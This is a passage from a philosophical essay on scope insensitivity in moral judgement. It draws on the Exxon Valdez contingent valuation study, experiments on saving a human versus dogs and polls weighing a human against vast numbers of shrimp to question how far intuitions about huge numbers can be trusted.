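Large numbers are harder to imagine. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska, Exxon hired economists to examine contingent valuation, a method of pricing environmental damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed 1,205 shoppers in two Georgia malls, asking how much their households would pay for wire-net covers to protect migrating waterfowl. About 400 shoppers read that 2,000 birds were at risk, about 400 read 20,000, and the rest read 200,000. The amounts were nearly the same across the three groups, although the number of birds varied a hundredfold.

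Exxon had an obvious interest in this result, because it expected to face damage claims based on the same method. The team concluded in *Experimental Contingent Values for Reducing Environmental Damage from Oil Spills* that the method doesn't give accurate values. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that Exxon put no pressure on them. The data were also rather messy, and the researchers had to exclude 29 per cent of the answers, many of which weren't numbers.

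Some of this pattern can be explained without assuming that people judged badly. A household that can spare $50 for birds can't pay a hundred times as much when there are a hundred times as many birds. And each shopper saw only one number, so nobody knowingly put the same price on 2,000 birds as on 200,000. But most people who consider an extreme case also see only one number. They read that 10^100 shrimp are in agony and report their reaction.

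People judge numbers better when they can compare them. In the boat experiments each participant saw all the numbers, and the share of adults who chose to save the human fell from 85 per cent against one dog to 61 per cent against a hundred. If the share kept falling by 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase, it would drop below half at about a thousand dogs. Nobody has tested this, and the decline might stop well before that, since some people would probably save the human over any number of dogs. But the experiments end at 100 animals, so they don't show that most adults would.

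The evidence at much higher numbers is thin and inconsistent. Most voters in Flo Bacus's polls put the human ahead of the shrimp but not the cats. Anyone who thought that no number of animals could outweigh a human should have answered both polls the same way. Replies to a post on X aren't a proper sample, and unlike the boat experiments, the polls didn't compare deaths with deaths.

Suppose someone refuses to let a stranger die for the sake of 10^100 shrimp and admits that he would feel exactly the same about a thousand. We can learn from his feeling what he thinks of a thousand shrimp, and perhaps of shrimp in general, but not much about 10^100, because the additional shrimp made no difference to it. He may still be right. If a human life has lexical priority over the suffering of shrimp, the number doesn't matter and we should expect him to be indifferent to it. But he would be just as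 indifferent if he had failed to grasp the number, so he needs an argument for lexical priority that doesn't rely on how the case feels.

Defenders of the shrimp have a similar but smaller difficulty. Nobody can imagine the Graham's number of shrimp that Bentham's Bulldog weighs against a millisecond of life, but here we don't need to, because a thousand shrimp seem enough to outweigh a millisecond. He and Bacus reach their enormous totals by multiplying up from comparisons we can roughly picture. If those comparisons are sound, only the multiplication remains in dispute. It depends on Addition and transitivity, which our feelings about vast numbers can't confirm either.

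A critic who wants to refute Equal Value can avoid these problems by using a case with one human and one dog in the water. Adults can picture that case easily, and they agree about it in surveys and in philosophy journals, even when they don't want to defend the way we treat animals. If the critic claims instead that the human must come before any number of dogs, he relies on a judgement that four in ten American adults did not share even when there were only a hundred dogs.
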